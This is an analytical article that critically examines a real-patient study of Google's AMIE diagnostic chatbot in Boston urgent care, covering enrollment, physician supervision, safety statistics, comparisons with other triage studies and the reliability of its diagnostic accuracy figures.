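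The switch solved the problem. Brodeur and colleagues write that they expected "only minimal" loss of performance, but they do not report results for the two models separately, so the published figures are averages over two versions of AMIE, each of which handled about half the patients.

An average like this can hide a large difference between the models. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 55 of the 98 cases. Suppose, for illustration, that Pro and Flash had each interviewed 49 of these patients, and that Pro was right in 32 cases and Flash in 23. The total would still be 55, but Pro would have been right 65% of the time and Flash 47%. Even that gap would not be statistically significant with so few patients. There is no particular reason to think the real gap was this large, but we can't rule it out from the combined figure.

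No supervisor had to stop a chat, but this safety record has the same problem. It covers about 50 conversations with each model, so it is weaker evidence about either one than 100 would be.

Separate results for each model would be useful but hard to interpret, because other things also changed during the study. The researchers doubled the payment to patients midway through, which may have attracted different people. Patients who chatted just before the model changed may have given AMIE lower ratings because they had to wait for its replies. A later trial could avoid much of this by keeping one model throughout or, if the model has to change, by randomly assigning patients to the old or new one.

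Google has released more than one new generation of models since then, and its strongest public model is now Gemini 4. AMIE has changed too, but Google has so far tested AMIE's live-video version only in simulations.

A newer model would probably diagnose at least as well as Gemini 2.5, so the Boston accuracy figures are more likely to understate than overstate what AMIE could do now. It is less certain that a newer model would behave as well with patients, because Brodeur and colleagues adjusted their prompts to the Gemini 2.5 models. The same prompts might make a different model more talkative, more confident or readier to recommend treatment. A clinic would need to check these behaviors again before using a newer AMIE, even if the prompts were unchanged.

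## Selecting and enrolling the patients

AMIE interviewed only patients who met the entry criteria, agreed to take part and managed to get online, regardless of which Gemini model was running. The patients in the final analysis accounted for about 7% of the practice's urgent care visits during the study.

### Who could take part

Participants had to be at least 18, already patients of the practice, and booked for a non-emergency urgent care visit about a single complaint. They also needed an active account on the practice's patient portal, a laptop or desktop computer, and English listed as the primary language in their electronic health record. The public registration, *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting* from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, also excludes follow-up and new-patient visits.

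Brodeur and colleagues explain three of the restrictions. Patients needed a computer so they could share their screens with the AI supervisor. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant because of constraints from the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them in the earlier simulations.

The reasons for the other rules are fairly easy to guess. A patient with one complaint will usually have one main diagnosis to compare with AMIE's list. An established patient has a chart, which the panel needed to determine that diagnosis. Someone with a possible heart attack shouldn't delay care to chat with AMIE. The researchers sent invitations through the portal. The English rule probably let supervisors and evaluators read every chat without a translator.

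All this is reasonable for a first study, but it made AMIE's job easier than it would be in ordinary primary care. Many patients bring more than one problem to an appointment, and they don't always mention the most important one when they book.

### Invitations and payments

A research coordinator screened the patients each day and sent eligible patients an information sheet through the portal. The sheet described the risks and stated that refusing would not affect their care. The team then phoned them. (In their blog post, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe the invitation as part of the booking process.) Patients who agreed by phone signed a consent form online and arranged a time for the chat.

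Urgent care visits are meant to happen soon after booking, so a patient booked for the same afternoon would have been hard to reach, enroll and match with a free supervisor. The participants may therefore over-represent people whose complaints could wait a few days.

The researchers offered $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview about it. Enrollment was slower than expected, so they raised the payments to $50 midway through the study. They do not report how many people joined before and after the increase, so it is unclear whether the money helped. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would presumably not pay patients, which might lower participation, though it might raise participation by dropping the research paperwork and the video call.

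The preprint describes a fixed rule for ending enrollment at 200 consents or 100 completed chats, whichever came first. The registration is looser, with a target of 100 to 200 patients and a plan to continue until "saturation of different diagnoses", presumably the point at which new patients stop bringing new kinds of problem. It also lists recruitment as the primary endpoint but omits it from the formal list of outcomes. Enrollment closed with the 100th completed chat, after roughly eight months at about three chats a week.

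The clinicians also volunteered. Eleven attending physicians, 61 residents and five nurse practitioners agreed to take part, out of 181 clinicians at the practice. The attendings were due to see 62 of the 100 patients, the residents 26 and the nurse practitioners 12. Any comparison between AMIE and "the PCPs" therefore depends heavily on 11 doctors who were willing to join a study of a chatbot.

### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

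The percentages in this table are calculated from the counts in the preprint. According to Live Well News, the journal version has the same numbers of patients who enrolled (114) and who completed both the chat and the appointment (98).

| Stage | Number | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 | 100% |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 9.6% |
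| Patients who signed the form and started the process of chatting | 114 | 7.9% |
| Patients who finished the chat | 100 | 6.9% |
| Patients who also attended the appointment | 98 | 6.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues write that approximately 10% of all urgent care visits "were enrolled in the study", which is true only if enrollment means agreeing on the phone to take part. Of the 140 people who agreed, 20 never completed the consent form and six completed it but missed the chat.

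The 9.6% figure is not an acceptance rate, because the 1,452 visits include people who were not eligible and may count some patients more than once. Brodeur and colleagues report the number of visits and the number of phone consents, but not how many patients they invited or how many declined. Nearly half accepted if they invited 300 people, but only about one in seven if they invited 1,000. The published figures are compatible with either rate, and the two would suggest very different things about how welcome such a chatbot is.

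Of the 114 patients who started, 14 did not finish. Seven had technical problems of their own or departed from the protocol, and five could not continue because the study's system failed. During the chat, the other two turned out to have concerns that the study excluded. The completion rate was 88%, which Brodeur and colleagues call high. Counting from the phone call, the rate was 71%.

Brodeur and colleagues also say that roughly 7% of enrolled patients could not complete the study because of problems with their devices. The figure seems to come from the group of seven, which also includes the protocol deviations. With the five system failures, 12 of 114 patients, or about one in ten, dropped out for technical or procedural reasons. Some of these losses may be specific to the study, since a finished product would not require patients to share their screens with a doctor. But Brodeur and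 colleagues acknowledge that their figure probably understates the problem, because the entry rules had already excluded people without a suitable computer.

The study excluded two patients late because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. Their charts listed other reasons for the visit, so a clinic that wanted to keep AMIE away from such complaints could not rely on its appointment list. AMIE or a human would have to identify the real concern during the conversation and respond to it.

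Two patients missed their appointments after the chat. One was outside Massachusetts on the day of a telehealth visit, and state law required the clinic to cancel it. The other's symptoms had cleared up. Both later followed up with their PCPs, and their charts showed no harm from the missed visits.

If AMIE reassured people too much, some might skip a doctor's visit they needed. Patients missed two visits, neither obviously because of AMIE, which is mildly encouraging. However, the study had no comparison group to show how many patients would have missed their appointments anyway. Brodeur and colleagues also concede that people who had signed a form and completed a supervised chat were probably more likely than most to turn up.

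### How participants compared with the clinic's patients

Brodeur and colleagues compare the 98 patients in the analysis with everyone who had an urgent care visit during the study.

| Characteristic | Study patients | Urgent care visits |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 51% under 50 | More than half over 60 |
| Women | 68% | 74% |
| White | 49% | 52% |
| Upper respiratory, ear, nose or throat problem | 14% | 18% |
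| Skin lesion, rash or bite | 13% | 7% |
| Back or neck pain | 12% | 5% |
| Joint pain or injury | 11% | 12.5% |
| Reaction to a medicine | 4% | 0.3% |
| Metabolic or endocrine problem | 0% | 6% |
| Other rare or complex diagnosis | 8% | 20.5% |

The percentages for all 98 patients understate how closely they match the clinic's visits on sex and race, because they include eight patients who skipped the survey that asked about both. Among the 90 who filled it in, about 74% were women and 53% were White, almost the same as for the clinic's visits. Of all 98 patients, 26% were Black or African American, 8% were Hispanic or Latino and 5% were Asian.

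Age is the clearest difference. The two groups' ages are grouped into different bands, but 51% of participants were under 50, so at most 49% could have been over 60, and the true figure is probably much lower. Brodeur and colleagues think the need for a computer skewed the sample toward younger people, which seems likely.

Older patients tend to have more illnesses and medicines to type in, so the study probably makes the interview look easier than it would be for the clinic's typical urgent care patient. It may also overstate AMIE's accuracy for that patient, though this is less certain.

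In the survey, 37% of participants used chatbots several times a week, while 38% used them less than once a month or never. About a quarter had asked one about their own health. Just over half said they were extremely confident in filling out medical forms alone, and 46% gave themselves the highest possible scores for skill with technology. There are no matching figures for the clinic's other patients, so it is hard to say whether these numbers are unusual. But the 20 participants the researchers interviewed gave curiosity about the technology as one of their main reasons for taking part. People who dislike the idea of talking to an AI about their health are probably underrepresented, which probably makes the satisfaction scores somewhat too high.

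Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that the study did not fully explore how literacy, technical skill or experience with chatbots affected the conversations. With 98 patients, any such analysis would have been rough.

### The mix of diagnoses

Brodeur and colleagues compared the two groups' diagnoses by having Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them into categories from a guide for teaching family medicine. Some differences between the groups are too large to be due to chance. If 6.4% of the clinic's visits involved a metabolic or endocrine problem, such as diabetes or thyroid disease, the probability of finding none among 98 randomly chosen visits would be 0.936^98, or about 1 in 650.

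The categories listed for the study add up to only 89 patients, although the stated total is 98. The clinic's percentages add up to roughly 100. If six of the nine missing patients had metabolic problems, the gap between the study and the clinic in that category would disappear. The study's excess of back and neck pain is more reliable, because adding patients to that category could only widen it.

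Some differences may also come from how the diagnoses were sorted into categories. The clinic's share of "rare/complex codes" is more than twice the study's. The category's name suggests that the clinic's diagnoses came from billing codes, which are harder to categorize when they are vague than the diagnoses from the panel's chart review in the study.

It is unclear whether the mix helped or hurt AMIE. Identifying metabolic problems often requires a blood test, so having few of them probably made AMIE's task easier. But the study had nearly twice the clinic's share of skin problems, which AMIE could not see. Reweighting the accuracy figures to match the clinic's usual mix would be one way to check, but nine categories, including dizziness, memory loss and asthma, have only one study patient each, so AMIE's accuracy in each would be either 0% or 100%.

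One patient's diagnosis fell under depression and anxiety, although the study excluded mental health complaints. The exclusion applied to the reason for the visit, not the diagnosis, and a physical symptom can have a psychological cause.

### Whom the results leave out

Brodeur and colleagues argue that the similarity between their participants and the clinic's other patients suggests that the findings generalize. The two groups were similar in sex and race, but they could still differ in most of what determines whether a typed interview works, such as age, eyesight, typing speed and how many problems a patient has.

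The results provide almost no evidence about people who own only a phone, would rather describe their symptoms in another language, or have several complaints at once. They also provide no evidence about how AMIE handles a pregnancy, a mental health crisis or an emergency. These patients are among those a mistake could harm most.

Allowing phones would probably be the easiest change for another trial. The obstacle was the screen sharing, not AMIE, and a supervisor could instead follow the conversation through the chat software. People without a computer could then take part, but typing might be even slower for some older patients, who may need to speak their answers.

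Running a trial in other languages would take more work. The study's survey listed Spanish, Mandarin, Portuguese, Cape Verdean, French, Haitian Creole and Russian as languages patients might speak at home, so the researchers evidently expected some of the practice's patients to speak them. A trial in Spanish would need supervisors who could read Spanish quickly enough to catch a mistake, and tests with Spanish-speaking actors beforehand. Including patients with mental health complaints would also require tests with actors first.

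Patients with several complaints would need a different scoring system, because AMIE might find the cause of one complaint but not another. A trial that included them could record a final diagnosis for each complaint.

The easiest improvement would be to count everyone the researchers invited and, where possible, record the age of those who declined and their reasons. A clinic deciding whether to offer AMIE needs to know how many of its patients would use it, and it can't estimate that from 100 completed chats without knowing how many patients were invited.

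## Supervising the chats and judging their safety

Nobody could be sure how AMIE would behave with a frightened or confused patient, so the protocol required a doctor to supervise every chat. This was expensive, but it protected the patients and provided the study's main safety measure, the number of chats cut off.

### A physician on every chat

Seven board-certified internists from Beth Israel Deaconess worked as AI supervisors, with one assigned to each chat. The supervisor was never the PCP the patient was about to see. Getting started was often the hardest part, because patients had to log in with a username and password created for the study and allow the call to use their microphone and screen. Some needed the supervisor to talk them through these steps. After that, the supervisor mostly watched.

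In their safety training, the supervisors learned to interrupt a chat if it met any of four criteria:

1. an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
2. significant emotional distress in the patient related to the AI;
3. potential for clinical harm, as identified by the supervisor from the conversation;
4. an explicit request from the patient to end the session.

"Potential for clinical harm" is much vaguer and harder to recognize than a request to stop, since it could cover anything from dangerous advice about a medicine to a missed sign of a stroke. Brodeur and colleagues deliberately left the criteria flexible so that many kinds of problem could count.

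When the chat ended, the supervisor held a debrief on the same video call. They addressed the patient's concerns, clarified anything confusing and corrected AMIE's errors, including hallucinations, which are statements that an LLM makes up. Supervisors then completed a short survey for every chat, recording whether a safety interruption had occurred and, if so, what type.

The study began with a pilot of ten patients and five attending physicians. Recruitment then paused, as planned, while hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. They made no changes to the protocol. A review this small can find common problems but can miss rarer ones. If something goes wrong in one chat in 50, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten.

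### No stops, but several corrections

The supervisors did not stop any chats for safety reasons. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe three occasions when a supervisor commented to the patient during or just after the chat. One supervisor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained which developments should prompt the patient to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation.

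The journal version has higher counts. Hits Radio reports that AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. Live Well News puts the total at "as many as six", presumably because the hallucination and one of the additions may have occurred in the same chat.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The hallucination is probably the misdated operation, and the two remarks about emergencies are probably among the five additions. That leaves about three additions that the preprint does not mention. The researchers may have counted smaller comments when they revised the paper, but this is a guess. The journal's figure is the better one to use because it is more recent and peer-reviewed. By that figure, supervisors corrected or supplemented about 6% of the chats.

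These comments are more informative than the absence of stops. Two of the three in the preprint concerned emergencies, even though clinic staff had already judged that the patients didn't have one. In the first case, the supervisor evidently thought that AMIE had left a dangerous possibility open. That sounds like "potential for clinical harm", yet it did not count as a stop. The supervisor's choice was reasonable, because a few questions could settle the matter without cutting off the chat. But the count of zero depends partly on the debrief, without which supervisors might have stopped some of these chats.

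One chat may have done some harm without meeting any criterion. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and made the patient anxious. In the preprint, PCPs who had seen AMIE's output completed 44 surveys, rating it harmless or somewhat harmless in 30, neutral in 13 and somewhat harmful in one, which seems to be the same case. There could be others, since these surveys cover fewer than half of the 98 visits.

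Mentioning cancer was not necessarily a mistake, since the PCP might have had to bring it up anyway if it was a realistic possibility. But a PCP can explain how likely it is and order a test right away, while AMIE's patients could wait up to five days for their appointments. In the study, they could at least ask the supervisor about it immediately.

The count of zero safety stops also omits the two patients whom the researchers excluded during the chat because of pregnancy-related and mental health concerns. Yet a mental health concern is one of the situations in which a clinic would most want a human to take over.

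### What zero in 100 shows

Zero events in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate above zero. To see how far above, suppose that every chat has the same probability *p* of a safety stop and that the chats are independent. The probability of 100 chats without a stop is then (1 − *p*)^100. The conventional upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

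We can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of safety stops, under the conditions of the study, is below about 3%. Dividing three by the number of chats, an approximation called the rule of three, gives roughly this limit. Many medical papers report a two-sided interval, which would put the limit at 3.6%.

The table shows how easily a small study can miss a rare event.

| True rate of the event | Chance of none in 100 chats | Chance of none in 3,000 chats |
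|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 74% |

A limit of 3% is reassuring for minor events but not for serious ones. A clinic could accept 3% of patients asking to end the chat, but no clinic should use AMIE if it mishandled a heart attack in 3% of chats. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the eight-month study, so a 3% rate would mean about 43 events if every visit began with a chat.

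Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 chats without a harmful event. That would take 20 years at the study's pace of 100 chats in eight months, or less than a year and a half if all of the practice's urgent care patients used AMIE. Evidence about rare harms will therefore have to come from much larger trials or from routine use, and somebody will still have to check those chats for harm.

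The 3% limit is also somewhat optimistic. For either of the two Gemini models alone, the limit is about 6%. More importantly, the limit applies to the rate at which supervisors stop chats, not the rate of dangerous moments. If supervisors recognized only half of the dangerous moments, the limit for those moments would double to about 6%. Other physicians later graded the transcripts, which might have exposed a serious mistake by a supervisor, but the researchers do not report how often a second physician would have stepped in when the supervisor did not. A future trial could measure this by removing the supervisor's comments from the transcripts and asking physicians to mark where they would have interrupted.

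Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients enough to measure the study's primary outcomes on safety and feasibility. That seems fair for feasibility and common problems, but 100 patients are too few to reliably detect the rare, serious mistakes that matter most in medicine.

### The conditions behind the safety record

A larger study with the same design would still leave some risks untested. Because the study screened out emergencies, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle one in the real world "remains unstudied". They add that AMIE "has been trained" to recommend immediate action, such as a trip to the emergency room, when necessary. But the clinic version had no medical fine-tuning, so "trained" can only refer to its general training and its instructions.

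The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, and people often behave differently when they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). Brodeur and colleagues think this probably made patients less likely to challenge AMIE, for instance with something they had read online about their condition. Such challenges can make an LLM's answers less safe. The supervisor's presence may also have affected whether the stop criteria were met. A bored patient might be reluctant to quit in front of a doctor, and a worried one might stay calmer knowing a doctor was on the line.

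Supervisors used the debrief to correct the errors they had noticed, before patients could act on them. This was clearly right for the patients, but it means we don't know what the errors would have led to. The patient who needed to hear when to seek emergency care might have been fine without the advice, or might have stayed at home too long. We can't tell from the patients' later charts, because those reflect the combined care they received from AMIE, a supervisor and a PCP.

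Brodeur and colleagues reply that they were deliberately cautious. A physician watched every chat from beginning to end, and the stop criteria were broad. AMIE also told patients what might be wrong with them, which is riskier than what chatbots did in most earlier studies with real patients. Other evaluations of chatbots with real patients have similarly reported few safety interventions. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that chatbots like AMIE "can be safe" for patients with "most urgent care complaints".

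The claim "can be safe" is reasonable if it means safe with a physician watching and a debrief afterwards. The phrase "most urgent care complaints" is harder to defend because several categories of diagnosis had only one patient each.

Five of the seven supervisors agreed to an interview after the study. They found AMIE thorough, usually agreed with its reading of the case, and compared it to a medical resident. Once a chat was under way, they mostly just observed. Their concerns were hypothetical. They doubted how well AMIE would judge urgency in a truly urgent case, and they thought it might encourage patients who were already too anxious about their health. They also warned of anchoring, in which a clinician holds on to the first diagnosis suggested and gives too little weight to later evidence. They wanted stronger safeguards for high-risk situations.

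### Would a chatbot recognize an emergency?

Researchers have tested other chatbots on triage, which is deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for consumers' health questions. They reported that it "under-triaged" 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how the study arrived at this figure and repeated part of the study with other models.

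Ramaswamy and colleagues used 30 pairs of written cases. One case in each pair contained only symptoms and history, while the other also had objective data, such as vital signs or laboratory results. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, which stood for monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. It could not ask questions and was instructed to use only the information in the message.

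Only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies, two of them asthma attacks and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The chatbot under-triaged 33 of the resulting 64, and this headline figure covers only those two illnesses.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

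| How the models received the case | How they answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | In their own words | 50% |

In every answer behind the 50% figure, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The scoring scale had no category for that, so the answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of the free-text answers also made the urgency depend on something the patient was asked to check or report, which a single-message test can't follow up. In a separate experiment with one asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could write freely.

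These results depend so much on the test format that the 51.6% can't be applied to AMIE. AMIE also has an advantage over the chatbots in these tests, because it can ask an asthma patient whether they are able to finish a sentence before it gives any advice. That helps only if it asks the question. When Google used actors to test the version of AMIE that leaves advice to a physician, that version asked about only 64% of the listed warning signs. The distinction between "today" and "in a day or two" would also matter a great deal to AMIE's patients, some of whom had appointments several days away.

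Written cases leave out another source of error, the patient. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding in the brain. They randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot and others to use any source they liked. They concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment.

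Small differences in wording could change a chatbot's advice completely. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two volunteers with the same dangerous scenario. One received emergency advice. The other called the pain a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room.

The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. AMIE also depends less on the patient's first description, since it asks follow-up questions and checks its summary with the patient. Still, the experiment is a reason to test AMIE's triage with people who, unlike medically trained actors, don't know which of their symptoms matter.

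Less is known about the mental health complaints that the Boston study excluded. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave 15 chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases and asked them to rate the urgency of each case and their confidence in that rating. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, each time with high confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their rated answers, so the confidence ratings carried almost no information. AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses was not a useful guide to their accuracy either. A clinic therefore can't safely reduce supervision by calling in a doctor only when the model reports low confidence.

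### Harm from advice that leaves something out

A chatbot can also harm a patient by failing to mention something. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often this happens when LLMs answer doctors' questions. Several people worked on both that study and the AMIE study, including Adam Rodman, a senior author of both.

The researchers started with real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and altered the details to protect the patients' identities. This gave them 100 cases in ten specialties, to which they added 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated how appropriate each action was and how much harm would follow from wrongly doing it or wrongly leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

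The main analysis covered 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a vital test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the LLMs.

One published example of a weaker answer came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran AMIE for the first half of the Boston study. A patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. Its answer was to go ahead with the next infusion, with precautions. A stronger answer, from a newer OpenAI model, was to hold the infusion and refer her urgently to an allergist. Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the scoring, so it does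 not show how often Gemini 2.5 Pro makes such mistakes.

The percentages would probably be lower for AMIE's patients. Wu and colleagues used cases difficult enough for a doctor to want a specialist's opinion, and they caution that their results may not apply to straightforward primary care visits. Their automated grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. They measured the potential harm if someone followed the advice as though it were complete, whereas AMIE's patients all had a PCP to see. Those patients also didn't see AMIE's management plans, which the clinical evaluators later rated about as safe as the PCPs' plans.

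The large share of omissions is more relevant to the Boston study, because a supervisor has to notice what AMIE has not asked or said, such as a missing question about chest pain. That is probably harder than spotting a false statement, like a wrong date for an operation, which is visible on the screen. The supervisors did catch some omissions, since most of their reported interventions added information, but it is unknown how many they missed.

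Wu and colleagues also tested 101 generalist physicians on these cases, with and without AI. Physicians with access to AI wrote better plans but often left out good suggestions the AI had made. Having a doctor in charge therefore does not guarantee that the patient benefits from everything useful the AI proposes.

Comparing AMIE with doing nothing also helps in judging its safety. Without the chat, a patient in Boston would have waited for the appointment with nobody asking about warning signs after the clinic's initial screening. If AMIE catches some emergencies that develop during the wait, it could make patients safer even if it misses others. But it could also reassure a patient who would otherwise have called the clinic. To find out which effect is larger, a trial would have to compare how often emergency care is delayed for patients who chat with AMIE and for patients who only wait.

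## Checking AMIE's diagnoses against the final diagnosis

Before judging AMIE's diagnoses, the researchers waited eight weeks for the clinic to work out, as far as it could, what was wrong with each patient.

### How the panel chose the final diagnosis

The panel of three internists then reviewed each patient's EHR without seeing AMIE's output. They read the PCP's notes and any later records, such as laboratory results, scans and specialists' notes, and chose what Brodeur and colleagues call "the most reasonable final diagnosis".

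"Most reasonable" is a fair description, because a primary care chart often contains no proof of the diagnosis. If a cough clears up without treatment, nobody will test for the virus that may have caused it. Eight weeks is usually long enough for a blood test or a scan, but some diseases take longer to diagnose. Brodeur and colleagues do not report how often the three internists disagreed, which would have shown how much the final diagnoses depended on judgment.

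### Scoring AMIE's lists

Two of the three internists then scored AMIE's lists against the final diagnoses. They used the five-point Bond/Graber scale, named after two of the researchers behind a 2012 evaluation of computer programs that suggest diagnoses. A list scores 5 if it includes the actual diagnosis, 4 if it includes "something very close, but not exact", and lower if it comes less close. When a list scored 4 or 5, the raters also noted how far down the list the matching diagnosis was.

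Those positions determine the top-*k* accuracy, the share of cases in which the final diagnosis is among the first *k* entries on the list. In the invented case of the man with a cough, AMIE's final list had a side effect of lisinopril in first place and asthma in fourth. If he changed his pill but kept coughing, and a breathing test then showed asthma, the list would count as a miss for top-1 and top-3 accuracy but as a hit for top-4 and above.

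The raters gave 80 of the 98 lists a 5, eight a 4, eight a 3, one a 2 and one a 1. Brodeur and colleagues counted the fours and fives as correct, which gives 88 of 98, or 90%. Counting only the fives would give 82%. If the raters had given all the threes a 4 instead, the figure would be 98%.

Counting the fours seems reasonable because the list is meant to prepare a PCP, and a near miss would often point them in the right direction. But the raters knew that AMIE had written the lists, and the difference between "very close" and merely related is a matter of opinion. The researchers could have addressed this by publishing the eight near misses alongside the final diagnoses.

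The researchers also do not list the ten diagnoses that AMIE missed. The score counts every miss equally, whether the patient had a strained muscle or a tumor, so a clinic can't judge from the 90% accuracy rate how dangerous the misses were.

### How far down the list the diagnosis was

| Entries counted | Cases with a match | Accuracy | Added by the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 55 | 56% | 55 |
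| First 2 | 68 | 69% | 13 |
| First 3 | 73 | 74% | 5 |
| First 4 | 78 | 80% | 5 |
| First 5 | 83 | 85% | 5 |
| First 6 | 85 | 87% | 2 |
| First 7 | 88 | 90% | 3 |
| First 8, 9 or 10 | 88 | 90% | 0 |

The exact top-3 figure is 74.5%, which the preprint rounds to 75%. The journal version seems to have kept these results. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) gives the same 90%, and Hits Radio reports 75% for the top three suggestions and "more than half" for the first.

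Entries after the seventh added no matches, so AMIE could have listed only seven conditions without losing any accuracy on these patients. In 15 cases, the right diagnosis was in fourth to seventh place, and these cases account for the whole difference between 75% and 90%. The list was probably least useful in these cases, because a PCP with a few minutes to prepare may give little thought to the sixth possibility, and a patient has no good way to tell that it is the right one.

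The top-1 and top-3 figures are therefore better measures of how well AMIE singled out the right diagnosis. The 90% figure is more relevant to whether AMIE would at least remind a PCP of the right possibility.

Brodeur and colleagues did not test how often a much cruder method, such as a printed list of common causes for each complaint, would have included the final diagnosis. Many primary care complaints have a few common causes, so a list of the seven most common causes of back pain would contain the final diagnosis for many patients with back pain. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 90% came from the interview and how much came from knowing the complaint.

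### How precise the figures are

With only 98 patients, chance could have moved any of these percentages noticeably. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed proportion and *n* is the number of cases. For 88 of 98 cases, *p* is 0.898, and the square root comes to about 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.06, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain AMIE's true accuracy for patients like these.

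The same formula gives 66% to 83% for the top three entries and 46% to 66% for the first. AMIE's first suggestion could therefore be right for anywhere from slightly under half to about two-thirds of such patients.

The formula is less reliable when a proportion is close to 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative that works better in that range, gives 82% to 94% for the full list, which is only a small difference. Both intervals account only for chance, so the true accuracy could be outside both if the final diagnoses were wrong or biased.

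### Cases with and without a confirming test

Brodeur and colleagues suspected that AMIE's accuracy might depend on how the clinic had reached the diagnosis. If a patient needed a blood test and a specialist, the panel had much more information than AMIE had when it wrote its list. Adam Rodman, a panel member, reviewed all the charts after the study and labeled each final diagnosis by whether a test had confirmed it and whether a specialist had helped make it.

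| | Test confirmed the diagnosis | No confirming test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist involved | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| No specialist | 32 | 35 | 67 |
| Total | 46 | 52 | 98 |

The preprint gives the figures 46, 52, 31 and 35, and the others follow by subtraction. The tests included imaging, laboratory work, pathology and electrocardiograms. More than half of the final diagnoses were not based on any such test, although Hits Radio describes AMIE's suggestions as matching "the eventual confirmed diagnosis". In 35 cases, the final diagnosis was the PCP's own diagnosis.

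AMIE did somewhat better in the 52 cases without a confirming test than in the 46 with one, but the difference was not statistically significant. That is only weak evidence that AMIE was similarly accurate in both groups, because with groups this small, the gap would have to be about 12 percentage points for the full list, or 20 for the first entry, to be significant.

The preprint shows each subgroup's accuracy only in graphs, but the published counts set a minimum for the tested cases. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 cases. Even if those included all 52 untested cases, the other 36 must have been among the 46 tested ones, so its accuracy there was at least 78%. It was probably no more than 89%, because AMIE did better in the untested group.

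This is a good result for a system that had only a typed conversation to work from. It also means that the 90% figure can't be mainly due to unproven diagnoses. But we learn almost nothing from the same calculation about AMIE's first suggestions, because all but three of the 55 correct ones could have been in cases without a test.

AMIE might score better when there is no test because patients who don't need one have simpler problems, like a cold or a pulled muscle, which are easier to recognize from a description. Or the final diagnosis in these cases may be less reliable in a way that favors AMIE. The study can't separate these explanations, and both may be partly right.

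### Could AMIE have influenced the final diagnosis?

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that when a complaint clears up by itself, the PCP's presumptive diagnosis is a "less robust reference standard" than one supported by a test or a specialist. If the PCP was wrong, the chart may not show it.

The bigger problem is that the PCP may have read AMIE's list before making the diagnosis. In the invented case, suppose the PCP reads that lisinopril is the most likely cause of the cough, agrees, and prescribes a different pill. Two weeks later the cough is gone. It might have gone anyway if a virus had caused it, but the chart now lists lisinopril as the cause. The panel accepts this, and AMIE gets a 5 for a diagnosis that it had suggested to the PCP.

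Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this incorporation bias, where a test's result helps determine the standard used to judge it. Hiding AMIE's output from the panel does not prevent this bias, because the output may already have influenced the PCP's notes. PCPs had read the transcript or summary before at least 44 of the visits, according to the surveys that Live Well News also cites, so this could have happened often.

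The 35 cases that depended on the PCP's judgment are the most vulnerable to AMIE's influence. Tests and specialists offer some protection, since AMIE's list can't change the result of a throat swab. But the list could affect which tests the PCP orders. A PCP who orders an X-ray to check for the condition at the top of the list may find something and stop looking for other causes.

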